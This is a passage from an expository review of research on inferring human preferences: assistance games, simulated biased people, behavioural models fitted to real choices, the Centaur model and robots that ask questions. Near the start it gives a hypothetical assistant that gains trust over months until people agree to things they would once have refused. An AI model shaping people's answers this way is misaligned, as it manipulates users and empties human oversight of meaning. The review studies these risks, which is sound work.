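A machine could instead keep several reward functions and leave some options unranked. Spizzirri replies that the machine still has to act, so it must weigh the values against each other, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, which isn't practical at scale. Astral Codex Ten adds that people want different things at different times, are sometimes wrong about what they want, and may want something but not its consequences.

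According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests treating preferences as choices between whole future lives, as though the person could watch a film of each and pick one. This would deal with a person who wants a cigarette now and wishes tomorrow that they hadn't smoked it. It does not help with someone who would watch both films and still be unable to choose, and according to the summary, Russell expects to need a much better understanding of human psychology.

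A more modest defence is that the off switch does not need a complete reward function. The calculation with +10 and −10 concerns a single action, and waiting is better than acting whenever the person's yes or no is more reliable than the machine's guess. Someone who couldn't rank two careers can still tell a robot not to throw away their letters. The defence is weaker over a longer period, because the formal definition of an assistance game keeps the person's reward function fixed while the machine's estimate of it changes. Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant that gains people's trust over months until they agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant has then partly shaped their answer, so it is no longer an independent check on the assistant's guess.

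## Simulated people with known biases

The proofs in the previous sections show how badly a learner can go wrong. To estimate how badly it usually does, researchers test it on simulated people. They write each simulated person's reward function, so they can compare it with the learner's answer, and they add a bias such as overconfidence. They can then repeat the test thousands of times and change only the bias, or only the learner's assumption about it, which nobody can do with a real person.

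### Writing biases into one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner can use to work out the value V(s) of every state:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′))

For each action, the planner adds the reward for reaching each possible next state s′ to the discounted value of being there, then averages over those states. The value of the present state is the highest of these averages. Values appear on both sides of the equation, so the planner starts from a guess and recalculates until they stop changing. Chan and colleagues change one part of the equation at a time, and each change produces a bias whose strength they can adjust.

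| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Replaces the best action's value with an average under the Boltzmann formula | With beta at 2, the person picks a drink worth 1 more only 88% of the time |
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales | With n at 2, a shop that opens 80% of the time seems to open 94% of the time |
| Optimism | Multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales | With ω at 1 and an open shop worth 1 more than a closed one, 80% seems like 92% |
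| Loss aversion | Replaces the size of each reward r with log(1 + r), then multiplies losses by c | With c at 2, a gain of 1 counts as 0.69 and a loss of 1 as −1.39 |
| Caring only about the peak | Counts the highest single reward instead of the sum | At the extreme setting, one coffee is as good as ten |
| Short-sightedness | Lowers γ, or ignores everything after h steps | With h at 1, the person never walks to the shop, because the walk itself costs 0.5 |
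| Hyperbolic discounting | Divides the reward plus the future value by 1 + k × future value | With k at 1, a reward of 1 counts as 1/2 a step earlier and 1/3 two steps earlier |

Chan and colleagues first tried these simulated people on 20 small decision problems with random transition probabilities. Each problem had 10 states and 2 actions, and each action could lead to two states. Leaving each of three particular states earned a reward with four possible values, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible reward functions. The learner started with all 64 equally likely, observed 3, 15 or 30 actions, and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation added no error.

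The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner finally gives to the true reward function. A learner that is certain of the true function scores 0. One that has learned nothing gives it a probability of 1/64 and scores 4.16, and one that has become confident in a false function can score far worse. The log loss of the café learner from the section on wrong models rose from 0.69 to 8 over ten mornings of evidence.

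### Mistaking a bias for noise

Researchers usually assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, whatever their actual biases. When Chan and colleagues gave the learner that assumption (with beta at 10) and a simulated person with a different bias, it often did worse than if it had ignored the person and kept its starting probabilities. The harm from using the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases when the model was correct.

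They illustrate the problem on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes in it and two rewards, one near the person and one farther away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can't see the distant reward, so they head for the near one. A Boltzmann-rational person would do that only if the near reward were not much smaller than the distant one. A learner that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational therefore concludes that the near reward is large, even when it is small.

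A learner with a rough model of the bias often avoided most of the loss in performance. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon, reduced performance less than treating short-sightedness as noise.

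This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's proof that any error in the discount factor, however small, can ruin the inference. The proof relies on potential shaping, which the simulation almost rules out. All 64 candidate reward functions give rewards only in the same three states, so reshaping one would almost never produce another. A real learner would get the same protection only if its list of candidates were as short and well chosen.

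### A short-sighted driver

For every bias except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found at least one strength at which a learner with the right model inferred the rewards better than it could from a rational person. They had expected a rational person to be the easiest to learn from. When the learner saw 30 actions, the most informative people were strong optimists (ω = 3.16), followed by people with n = 0.1, who have the reverse of an illusion of control and would think that the shop opens 53% of the time.

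In one example, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two cars are travelling at a speed of 0.8, while staying close to a target speed of 1.2. The learner has to work out which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so the learner can't infer the weight from watching. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if the weight is low. If it is high, they pass the front car by going off the road, because they don't look far enough ahead to see why that is a bad idea.

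| Steps the driver plans ahead | Learner's log loss | Corresponding probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

The last row gives the learner's starting point, with four equally likely weights. The loss in the first row matches a case where two weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, so any observed action narrows the four candidates to two. The loss in the second row matches a split of one and three. Behaviour is informative when it varies with the person's preferences, and the best action is often the same for different preferences. The occasional mistakes of a Boltzmann-rational tea drinker help a learner because how often they happen depends on the drinker's preferences.

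Chan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that irrationality "fundamentally helps" inference, which goes further than their results. Each bias made inference worse at many strengths, especially extreme ones, and their statistical test compared a rational person with the best setting they had found for each bias. The advantage also depends on the learner having a precise model of the bias, which the experimenters supplied. They suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Like the teaching in assistance games, this would reduce the person's reward, and it could be unsafe in tasks such as driving.

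### Gridworlds and a moon lander

Hong and colleagues varied the size of a bias to test whether small errors in the learner's model lead to small errors in the inferred rewards, as their second theorem predicts when its assumption holds. In three grids of 8 × 4 squares, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Squares of lava, worth 0, trapped anyone who entered them, and 30% of moves went in the wrong direction. The learner was given all of this except the goal's value, which it estimated from 64 possible values between 1 and 4.

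Hong and colleagues simulated one person who underestimated the chance of a wrong move, and so took the dangerous route to the goal too readily, and another who discounted the future too much and settled for the waypoint. The learner assumed that both were Boltzmann-rational with correct beliefs. As each bias increased, the gap between the learner's model and the person's behaviour grew. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally to this gap, without sudden jumps.

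The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to work out the pad's location from how the craft flew. The simulated pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways or had stopped training early, and each test used 10,000 recorded observations.

Hong and colleagues then recorded 10 people playing the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly on the two courses where the pad was off to one side. A learner that assumes they are good pilots could therefore infer that the pad is nearer the middle than it is. Hong and colleagues started with a model of a nearly perfect pilot and mixed in increasing amounts of the imitation of the real players. The more closely the model resembled the players, the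 more accurately the learner located the pad.

This is better evidence about people than a programmed bias, because nobody had to guess what mistakes the players would make. But the experimenters set the goal and pooled ten players into one average player. The learner also improved because the experimenters gave it a growing share of the right answer, which was a model trained on the same players while they pursued known goals. A machine trying to find out what someone wants doesn't have such a model. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, either a goal's value or a pad's position, so the learner had few ways to be badly wrong.

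### Options the person never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had, as Jeon and colleagues warned. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper one that contains more. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Every further purchase would make the robot more confident in its mistake, as with the café learner.

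Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava. Each person chose the best route from a limited list. The robot assumed a different list when inferring how much the person disliked lava and long journeys. The loss is how much less reward the robot got than a robot given the right list, on a scale where reaching the goal is worth 2. Each row of the table averages 24 cases.

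| Was the best route on the person's list? | Robot's assumed list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds routes the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds routes the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

Wrong lists usually did no harm, and the median loss was 0 in every row. The first two rows are exact mirror images. If the person picks the same route from either list, the robot's loss from assuming list X when the truth is Y equals its gain from the opposite mistake. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely. A negative loss means that the wrong list happened to push the robot closer to the truth.

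The average in the last row is 2.059 because of a few very bad results, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person can choose between two bad routes and takes the one that crosses slightly less lava. The robot's list includes that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route. The person therefore seems to have picked the longest route, with the most lava, and the robot concludes that they like lava and long journeys, which is the opposite of the truth. The robot makes this mistake whenever the person's choice is the worst option on its list.

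Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list of options, since a long list is more likely to contain something worse than what the person chose. This doesn't help the peanut shopper, whose robot went wrong by adding an option that the shopper never saw. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot's list also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The robot lost 0.67 because of that extra route. When a list is too short, the robot can at least detect the error if the person does something that isn't on it, and can then fall back on a safe default.

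### Learning the bias from data

When nobody can specify a person's bias in advance, a machine might be able to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. They programmed six kinds of simulated people. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, one overestimated the chance that a move would go as planned, and one underestimated it. The other two discounted hyperbolically. The naive one gave in to small rewards along the way, while the sophisticated one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous path around it. Adding a noisy version of each brought the total to twelve.

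Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out learning both the bias and the rewards from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. All their methods assume that the person plans in the same way on every grid. One method also assumes that the learner already knows the rewards on some grids. It trains a neural network on 7,000 grids to predict the person's behaviour from the rewards, then adjusts the rewards on 1,000 other grids until the network's predictions match what the person did. Another method assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

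The table shows the reward a machine earns by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have earned. The figures are averages over the six people without noise and the six with it.

| Learner | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes the person is optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Network, assumes the person is optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
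| Network, assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the bias from grids with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, starts from an optimal person and adjusts | 87 | 86 | 86 |

Networks that learned the bias recovered more reward than networks that assumed one. But Shah and colleagues' main conclusion was that this gain was smaller than the loss from using a network instead of exact planning. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 87%. The table supports this conclusion for people without noise, but not for noisy people. The exact planner had the wrong model of noisy people and recovered only about half as much reward as that network.

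When they left out the initial training on an optimal planner, the machine recovered only 2.6% of the reward, although its network predicted people's moves better. On new grids with the same rewards and rearranged walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the network with the initial training. Christiano's warning that accurate prediction does not reveal what a person wants applies even to this small task.

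Better methods have since removed most of the loss in performance from using a network. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the person. With 5,000 examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, the network came close to the maximum score for all twelve of Shah and colleagues' simulated people. The method also worked with a simulated robot arm whose demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 is no progress and 1 is delivery to the right spot, the arm scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 when it had the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

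Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, such a learner does as well as the behaviour allows, even if the person's mistakes follow no known formula. The training data must come from people who behave like the person the machine will serve and whose rewards are known. The difficulty therefore shifts from modelling the person to collecting examples, all of which came from a simulator in these experiments.

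### A person who forgets

The biases so far distort how a person plans. Someone can also plan perfectly from a faulty memory, as when they look for their phone where they left it yesterday. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model this with a T-shaped maze. The person looks at an object in a room at the bottom, walks up the corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the top. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with a fixed probability, the forgetting rate. At a rate of 0.4, the memory of a single glance has a 22% chance of surviving three steps.

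Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated person to do as well as possible at each rate of forgetting. With perfect memory, it looked once and went straight to the correct end. At a rate of 0.4, it stayed in the room for extra looks, and at 0.7 it left, forgot and went back to check. At 1, it guessed without looking. An observer who didn't know about the forgetting might think that the person who keeps going back likes the room.

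Their learner simulates what the person would remember and believe at each of 11 forgetting rates, then raises the probability of the rates that best explain the person's next move. Several rates can lead to similar moves, so in one run it took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6. After 100 steps its average error was about 0.009. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people alone when their rate was 0.3 or less, remind more forgetful people of what they had seen, and give direct instructions to those at 0.9 or above, who would soon forget a reminder.

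Here the learner infers a limitation, the person's rate of forgetting, rather than a preference. It is given the maze, the person's goal and a model of how forgetting works. Telling a poor memory from an unusual goal would be harder, because either could explain why the person returns to the room.

### Biases that nobody programmed

Chan and colleagues did not recruit volunteers because an experimenter can't give a volunteer one chosen bias and doesn't know the volunteer's true rewards. People have a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists have yet to discover. The simulated people in these studies have one bias each, sometimes with random noise added, and the bias stays at the same strength throughout. Real people are less consistent. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model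 to people playing road-crossing and driving games and found that how far ahead people seemed to plan depended on the situation as well as on the player.

In their most encouraging results, Chan and colleagues also gave the learner the type of bias in advance, but behaviour alone may not reveal the type. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for one kind of fixed bias in how people perceive success and failure, a biased person's actions look exactly like those of an unbiased person in a different environment.

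The studies are also less independent than they may seem. Anca Dragan of Berkeley co-wrote four of them (those led by Chan, Hong, Freedman and Shah), and Schwarzer and colleagues reused Shah's grids and simulated people. Researchers also tend to leave out biases that are hard to express on a grid. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people think events are more likely if they come to mind easily. Shah and colleagues saw no obvious way to put this into their task, so they programmed simple overconfidence and underconfidence instead.

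## Models fitted to the recorded behaviour of real people

Researchers compare behavioural models by fitting each one to part of a record of real people's choices and testing how well it predicts the rest. The usual score is again the log loss, calculated from the probability the model gave to each choice the person made and averaged over all the choices. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

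The model that predicts best may still be wrong about what people want, as the café example showed. Some researchers therefore teach people a reward function, so that they can check models against a known goal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) did this, excluded participants who failed a comprehension test, and then measured the probability that rival models assigned to the remaining participants' choices. This tests how well each model describes people's choices, but only for a goal that the experimenters picked.

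### One beta is not enough

Money gives similar control, because experimenters can assume that people prefer more of it. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people. Each person played 20 games against another player, with two options per player and all payoffs on the screen. The researchers scored each model on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained on the same data without any theory of choice gets 100%.

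Perfectly rational play, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, scored 24%. The Boltzmann formula with one beta for all 2,416 games, combined with some risk aversion and one step of reasoning about the opponent, scored 82%, so it captures much of what people do. When Zhu and colleagues allowed two steps of reasoning and used neural networks to set the noise separately for each game, the score rose to 96%.

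People chose more erratically in games that were harder to work out, for example because each option was better in some respects and worse in others. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less sure of their choices in games that the researchers' index rated as more complex, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

A learner that assumes a single beta for all choices will misjudge these preferences. Suppose someone has a beta of 2 for easy choices and 0.5 for hard ones, and the better option is always worth 1 more than the other. They pick it 88% of the time when the choice is easy and 62% when it is hard. A learner that uses a beta of 2 throughout will infer that the better option in the hard choices is worth only 0.25 more. Choosing a pension is harder than choosing a drink, so this learner could underestimate how much people care about their pensions.

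Chatbot developers usually make the same simplification. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a fixed beta treats every departure from the person's reward function as uniform random noise, even when a systematic bias caused it. The paper proposes adjusting beta instead.

Another weakness of the formula, which no value of beta fixes, is that it assumes the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose someone likes tea and coffee equally and has each half the time. If a second jar of the same coffee is added, the formula predicts that they will choose each of the three options a third of the time, although most people would go on drinking tea half the time. With beta at 1, a learner given data showing 50% tea and 25% coffee from each jar infers that tea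 is worth 0.69 more than coffee.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) proves that the Boltzmann formula is the only consistent choice rule if this independence and two other conditions hold, and describes what happens when the independence fails. In chatbot training, a reward function fitted with the Bradley-Terry model systematically misranks answers when one kind of answer has many near-duplicates among the candidates. Economists have long corrected for this kind of problem with McFadden's 1978 nested logit model, which groups similar options so that they mainly take probability from each other. To use it, the learner has to know which options people regard as similar.

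People also differ in which rule they follow. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) includes a reanalysis of older experiments on how people weigh prior odds against new evidence. A "noisy Bayesian" weighs the two correctly and then makes random errors when choosing. In one set of experiments, 32% of people fitted this description when the task used six balls and 77% when it used seven. In a later laboratory experiment the share was 45%. In an online one with 30 people, nobody fitted it. 62% relied too much on the prior odds and the rest too much on the evidence. A learner that assumed everyone was a noisy Bayesian would be wrong about many of these people, underestimating how much some rely on the prior odds and how much others rely on the evidence.

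Even a complete record of someone's choices may not reveal which rule they follow. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) uses data on people's choices from every possible menu of two or more items, drawn from either four dresses (11 menus) or five ponchos (26 menus). Many people's choices fitted a single ranking only approximately. These people may have been choosing the option they ranked highest, with occasional slips, or following a simpler rule without any slips. The researchers could discard people whose choices fitted a model no better than random choices might, but they saw "little hope" of a definitive answer about which rule the others followed.

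### Looking a few seconds ahead

Maximum causal entropy also assumes that people look ahead without limit. Kim and colleagues, who found that foresight varies with the situation, compared the two assumptions using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated three-lane road.

Their learner trains several policies that share one reward function but look ahead by different amounts, from 2 to 10 steps at the crossing and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds on the road. It then finds the mixture of these policies that best fits people's behaviour in each situation. The researchers held out 8 of the 40 road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table shows how often people took the action to which each model gave the highest probability.

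| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Infers rewards, unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| Infers rewards, one fixed depth of foresight | 61% | 65% |
| Infers rewards, foresight varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copies behaviour without inferring rewards | 69% | 79% |

Varying the foresight improved prediction in both games, but copying predicted better still. In the overtaking game, a simple rule about the time left before a collision also predicted better than varying the foresight. It too reached 79%, but it reached only 49% at the crossing. Copying has an advantage in predicting single actions because copying programs are trained to do that. When the programs crossed the road by themselves, the success rate of the learner with varying foresight differed from the participants' by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for copying and 28 for unlimited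 foresight.

The better model of planning hardly changed the inferred rewards. Their correlation with the rewards inferred using the model with unlimited foresight was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game, nearly as high as the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Under both models, the inferred reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still in all ten crossing situations that the researchers compared, although participants more often stood still in six of them. On this account, people wait because of how they plan, but someone who simply liked to wait could behave the same way.

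Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. People who reported more anxiety varied their foresight less between situations, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for people's scores. In the overtaking game, more impulsive people changed their foresight more when another vehicle was near. A similar pattern at the crossing was too weak to rule out chance. The samples are small, and an anxiety questionnaire only indirectly tests whether the model describes someone's planning correctly.

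### What the person noticed and what the record left out

A driver who crosses a patch of ice may enjoy the thrill or may not have noticed the ice. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver saw everything, so it has to explain the route by a preference or by random error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) includes such oversights in its model of behaviour. The modelled driver attends to only some of the objects in a scene, because each one takes effort to keep in mind, and plans as if the others did not exist. Biases make some kinds of object more likely to get attention. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may be more likely to look out for ice than someone from southern California.

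They tested this model on simulated drivers, although earlier work had applied the underlying theory of attention to people in simple tasks. In one scene on a small grid, a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice drove over two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. Banerjee and colleagues gave an ordinary learner the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the rate of random actions, the discount factor and beta. Even with the best combination of these settings, the driver it simulated mostly visited the first patch and avoided the second, and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Unlike in the café example, the wrong explanation also predicted the driver's behaviour badly, so a researcher with enough recordings could have noticed that something was missing.

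Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, while a program drove the car of interest. The learner was given the rewards of 215 simulated drivers and the three kinds of visual cue to consider. From 80 runs, or about 12 minutes of driving, it could estimate how strongly each driver favoured each kind of cue. Banerjee and colleagues call tests on human behaviour an important next step. So far, the result shows only that the calculation is feasible in realistic traffic.

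The learner can also lack information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the record leaves out blood pressure, a learner infers that B is the better treatment and that doctors make a mistake with one patient in four. A machine that acted on this would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

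Their method first fits one reward function to all the recorded decisions. It then holds that function fixed and adds to each patient's stay the smallest extra reward that makes the clinicians' decisions look close to optimal. The size of the extra reward estimates how much relevant information the record may lack. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the average size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more information.

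They applied the method to real intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| What the learner could see | Decisions matched by the shared reward function | Decisions matched with the extra rewards | Average size of the extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly informative measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
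| All 14 clinical measurements and time | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |

Adding useful measurements cut the extra rewards by more than half, and adding weakly informative ones made almost no difference, as one would expect if the method measures missing information. However, the 89% does not show how well the method predicts new decisions, because Benac and colleagues fit each stay's extra reward to the same decisions it then explains, and a large enough extra reward can explain any decision.

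The method also assumes that the clinicians were nearly always right. If one doctor gives fluids out of habit, it will treat the habit as a response to something missing from the record. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the record is complete and the doctor erred. Benac and colleagues say the choice between these assumptions depends on whether one trusts the data or the doctors more. Notes on what each clinician knew at the bedside would help show which assumption is right, but the intensive care records do not contain them.

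### A language model trained on ten million choices

Researchers can train a large model to predict people's behaviour instead of choosing a formula. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built one called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They used plain-text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in its training data. They scored its predictions by log loss.

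| Test | Centaur | Llama before the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with an extra option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The first row means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what a person did, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It did better in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model.

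Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, dispute what this shows. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Suppose one of two options pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap halfway through the experiment. A model that always predicts people will repeat their last choice is right on nearly every trial, missing only those where they switch. But if the model makes the choices itself, it never switches, even after the rates swap.

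Centaur had some of this problem. When Namazova and colleagues had it play the game on its own, in some runs it kept choosing the option that had stopped giving rewards. Llama predicted choices less well but adapted more convincingly. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning program, so this test is only indirect evidence about people. In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not when it played on its own. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur scored about as much as people did in the same game (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. They summarised each run as a whole, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often the model picked the better option from one choice to the next.

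In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed the text that Centaur received in the four tasks where it had predicted people best. When they replaced the instructions with an order to always press J, a model that followed instructions should have predicted J every time, but Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. In two of the four, it did so even when given only the list of keys the person had pressed. It predicted better with the full text, so it used some of the context, but much of its success seems to come from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

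The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) objects that Centaur does not explain how people think, so it could fit impossible behaviour, such as better memory for longer lists of words, just as well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's outputs cannot establish that a system works as people do.

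For preference inference, these objections matter less than the fact that Centaur predicts which button someone will press but contains no separate estimate of what they wanted. It is therefore at best an approximation to the table of predicted behaviour that Christiano's problem takes as given. It could still be a useful benchmark, like the neural network in the study of games, because a behavioural model that predicts much worse than Centaur must be missing some regularity in what people do.

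Centaur may also help researchers find better behavioural models. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments in which Centaur simulated 25 participants at a time. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and found that theories developed from simulated data can generalise to people.

### Asking about what the behaviour left unclear

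A learning system can query the person when a record doesn't show whether they were indifferent or inattentive. Suppose someone guides a robot arm three times as it carries a mug of coffee. The mug stays upright each time but passes 10, 30 and 50 centimetres from a laptop. The person may not care how close the mug comes to the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the coffee.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature of the task its own beta. If the beta for the laptop is 0, the robot can learn nothing from the person's movements about how much the laptop matters to them. The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from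 these, it gives most weight to the feature it asked about.

They tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations in three conditions: after a bare request, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature was unclear. The quality of the robot's preferred routes was measured on a scale where 1 is the whole range from the worst route to the best. Quality rose by 0.021 when people heard which feature was unclear, but fell by 0.018 after the bare request and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

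The gain was small and depended on how the robot used the demonstrations. When it weighted every feature equally, demonstrations given after the explanation also lowered the score, by 0.017. When it used the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. People did not find the task less demanding when the robot named the feature. Five of the 12 preferred that condition, and another five preferred watching the robot.

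The study also left out the hardest part, which is finding the right feature to name. The researchers chose that feature for the robot, and used only simulations to test whether the robot could find it. They also told every participant to keep the mug away from the laptop and from people. Since no participant was free to be indifferent, the study could not show whether asking separates indifference from inattention.

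In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reduced the work for the person. The robot shows two routes and asks which is better, instead of requesting another demonstration. It keeps what it has learned about the features the person demonstrated well, starts afresh on the unclear ones, and assumes that features a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, hardly matter. It then picks the pair of routes whose comparison should be most informative, and tells the person which feature to focus on.

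In simulations with few questions, these starting beliefs gave results up to 30.8% better than the standard method, which trusts the first demonstrations on every feature. In a study with real users, the starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the rewards the robot recovered, and they worked better together. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of every feature that could matter. If someone minds the arm's noise and noise is not on the list, the robot will never ask about it.

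## Trials of assistants that must guess the user's goal

A model that predicts a person's next choice may still help them little. To measure help directly, experimenters give a person a goal, hide it from the machine, let the two work together, and compare the result with what the person achieves alone. Because the experimenters assigned the goal, they can score everything the machine does against it. The behaviour still comes from real people, with their own pace, habits and mistakes.

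This arrangement is called an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments with such games used fewer than 20 possible goals, usually on small grids where the player collected things like lemons or gemstones. Their own game has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### A house the assistant can't see

The game is a simplified version of Minecraft on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The player and the assistant can move, place a block or break one. There are over 20,000 possible actions, counting each cell and kind of block separately, but most are impossible at any given moment because the cell is out of reach or has no block to break. The goals are houses that volunteers designed freely in an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit the grid and used different houses for training and testing.

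The player sees the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the player's actions. Both gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose one for each wrong change.

The assistant can dig the foundation once the player has marked out the edge of the house. Adding decorations requires knowing much more about the player's goal. The tea and coffee learner had two probabilities to update, but no computer can store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The assistant also has to plan under uncertainty. It may do better to wait and see where the player puts the next wall than to guess now, and the value of waiting depends on what the player would do for each house they might have in mind.

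### An assistant that learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The program plays many games, and PPO gradually makes the actions that led to more reward than expected more likely, and the others less likely. A program trained this way built the houses easily when it could see the blueprint, but built 0% of the house when it couldn't.

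Early in training the assistant knows nothing about houses or players, so nearly every block it places or breaks is wrong and loses a point, while standing still loses nothing. PPO therefore discourages the assistant from building before it has learned to interpret the player's actions. The score is also noisy because it includes the player's actions as well as the assistant's, over games of up to 1,500 steps, and because even a sensible guess loses a point when it turns out wrong. The assistant has to use this one score to learn both what the player is building and how to help.

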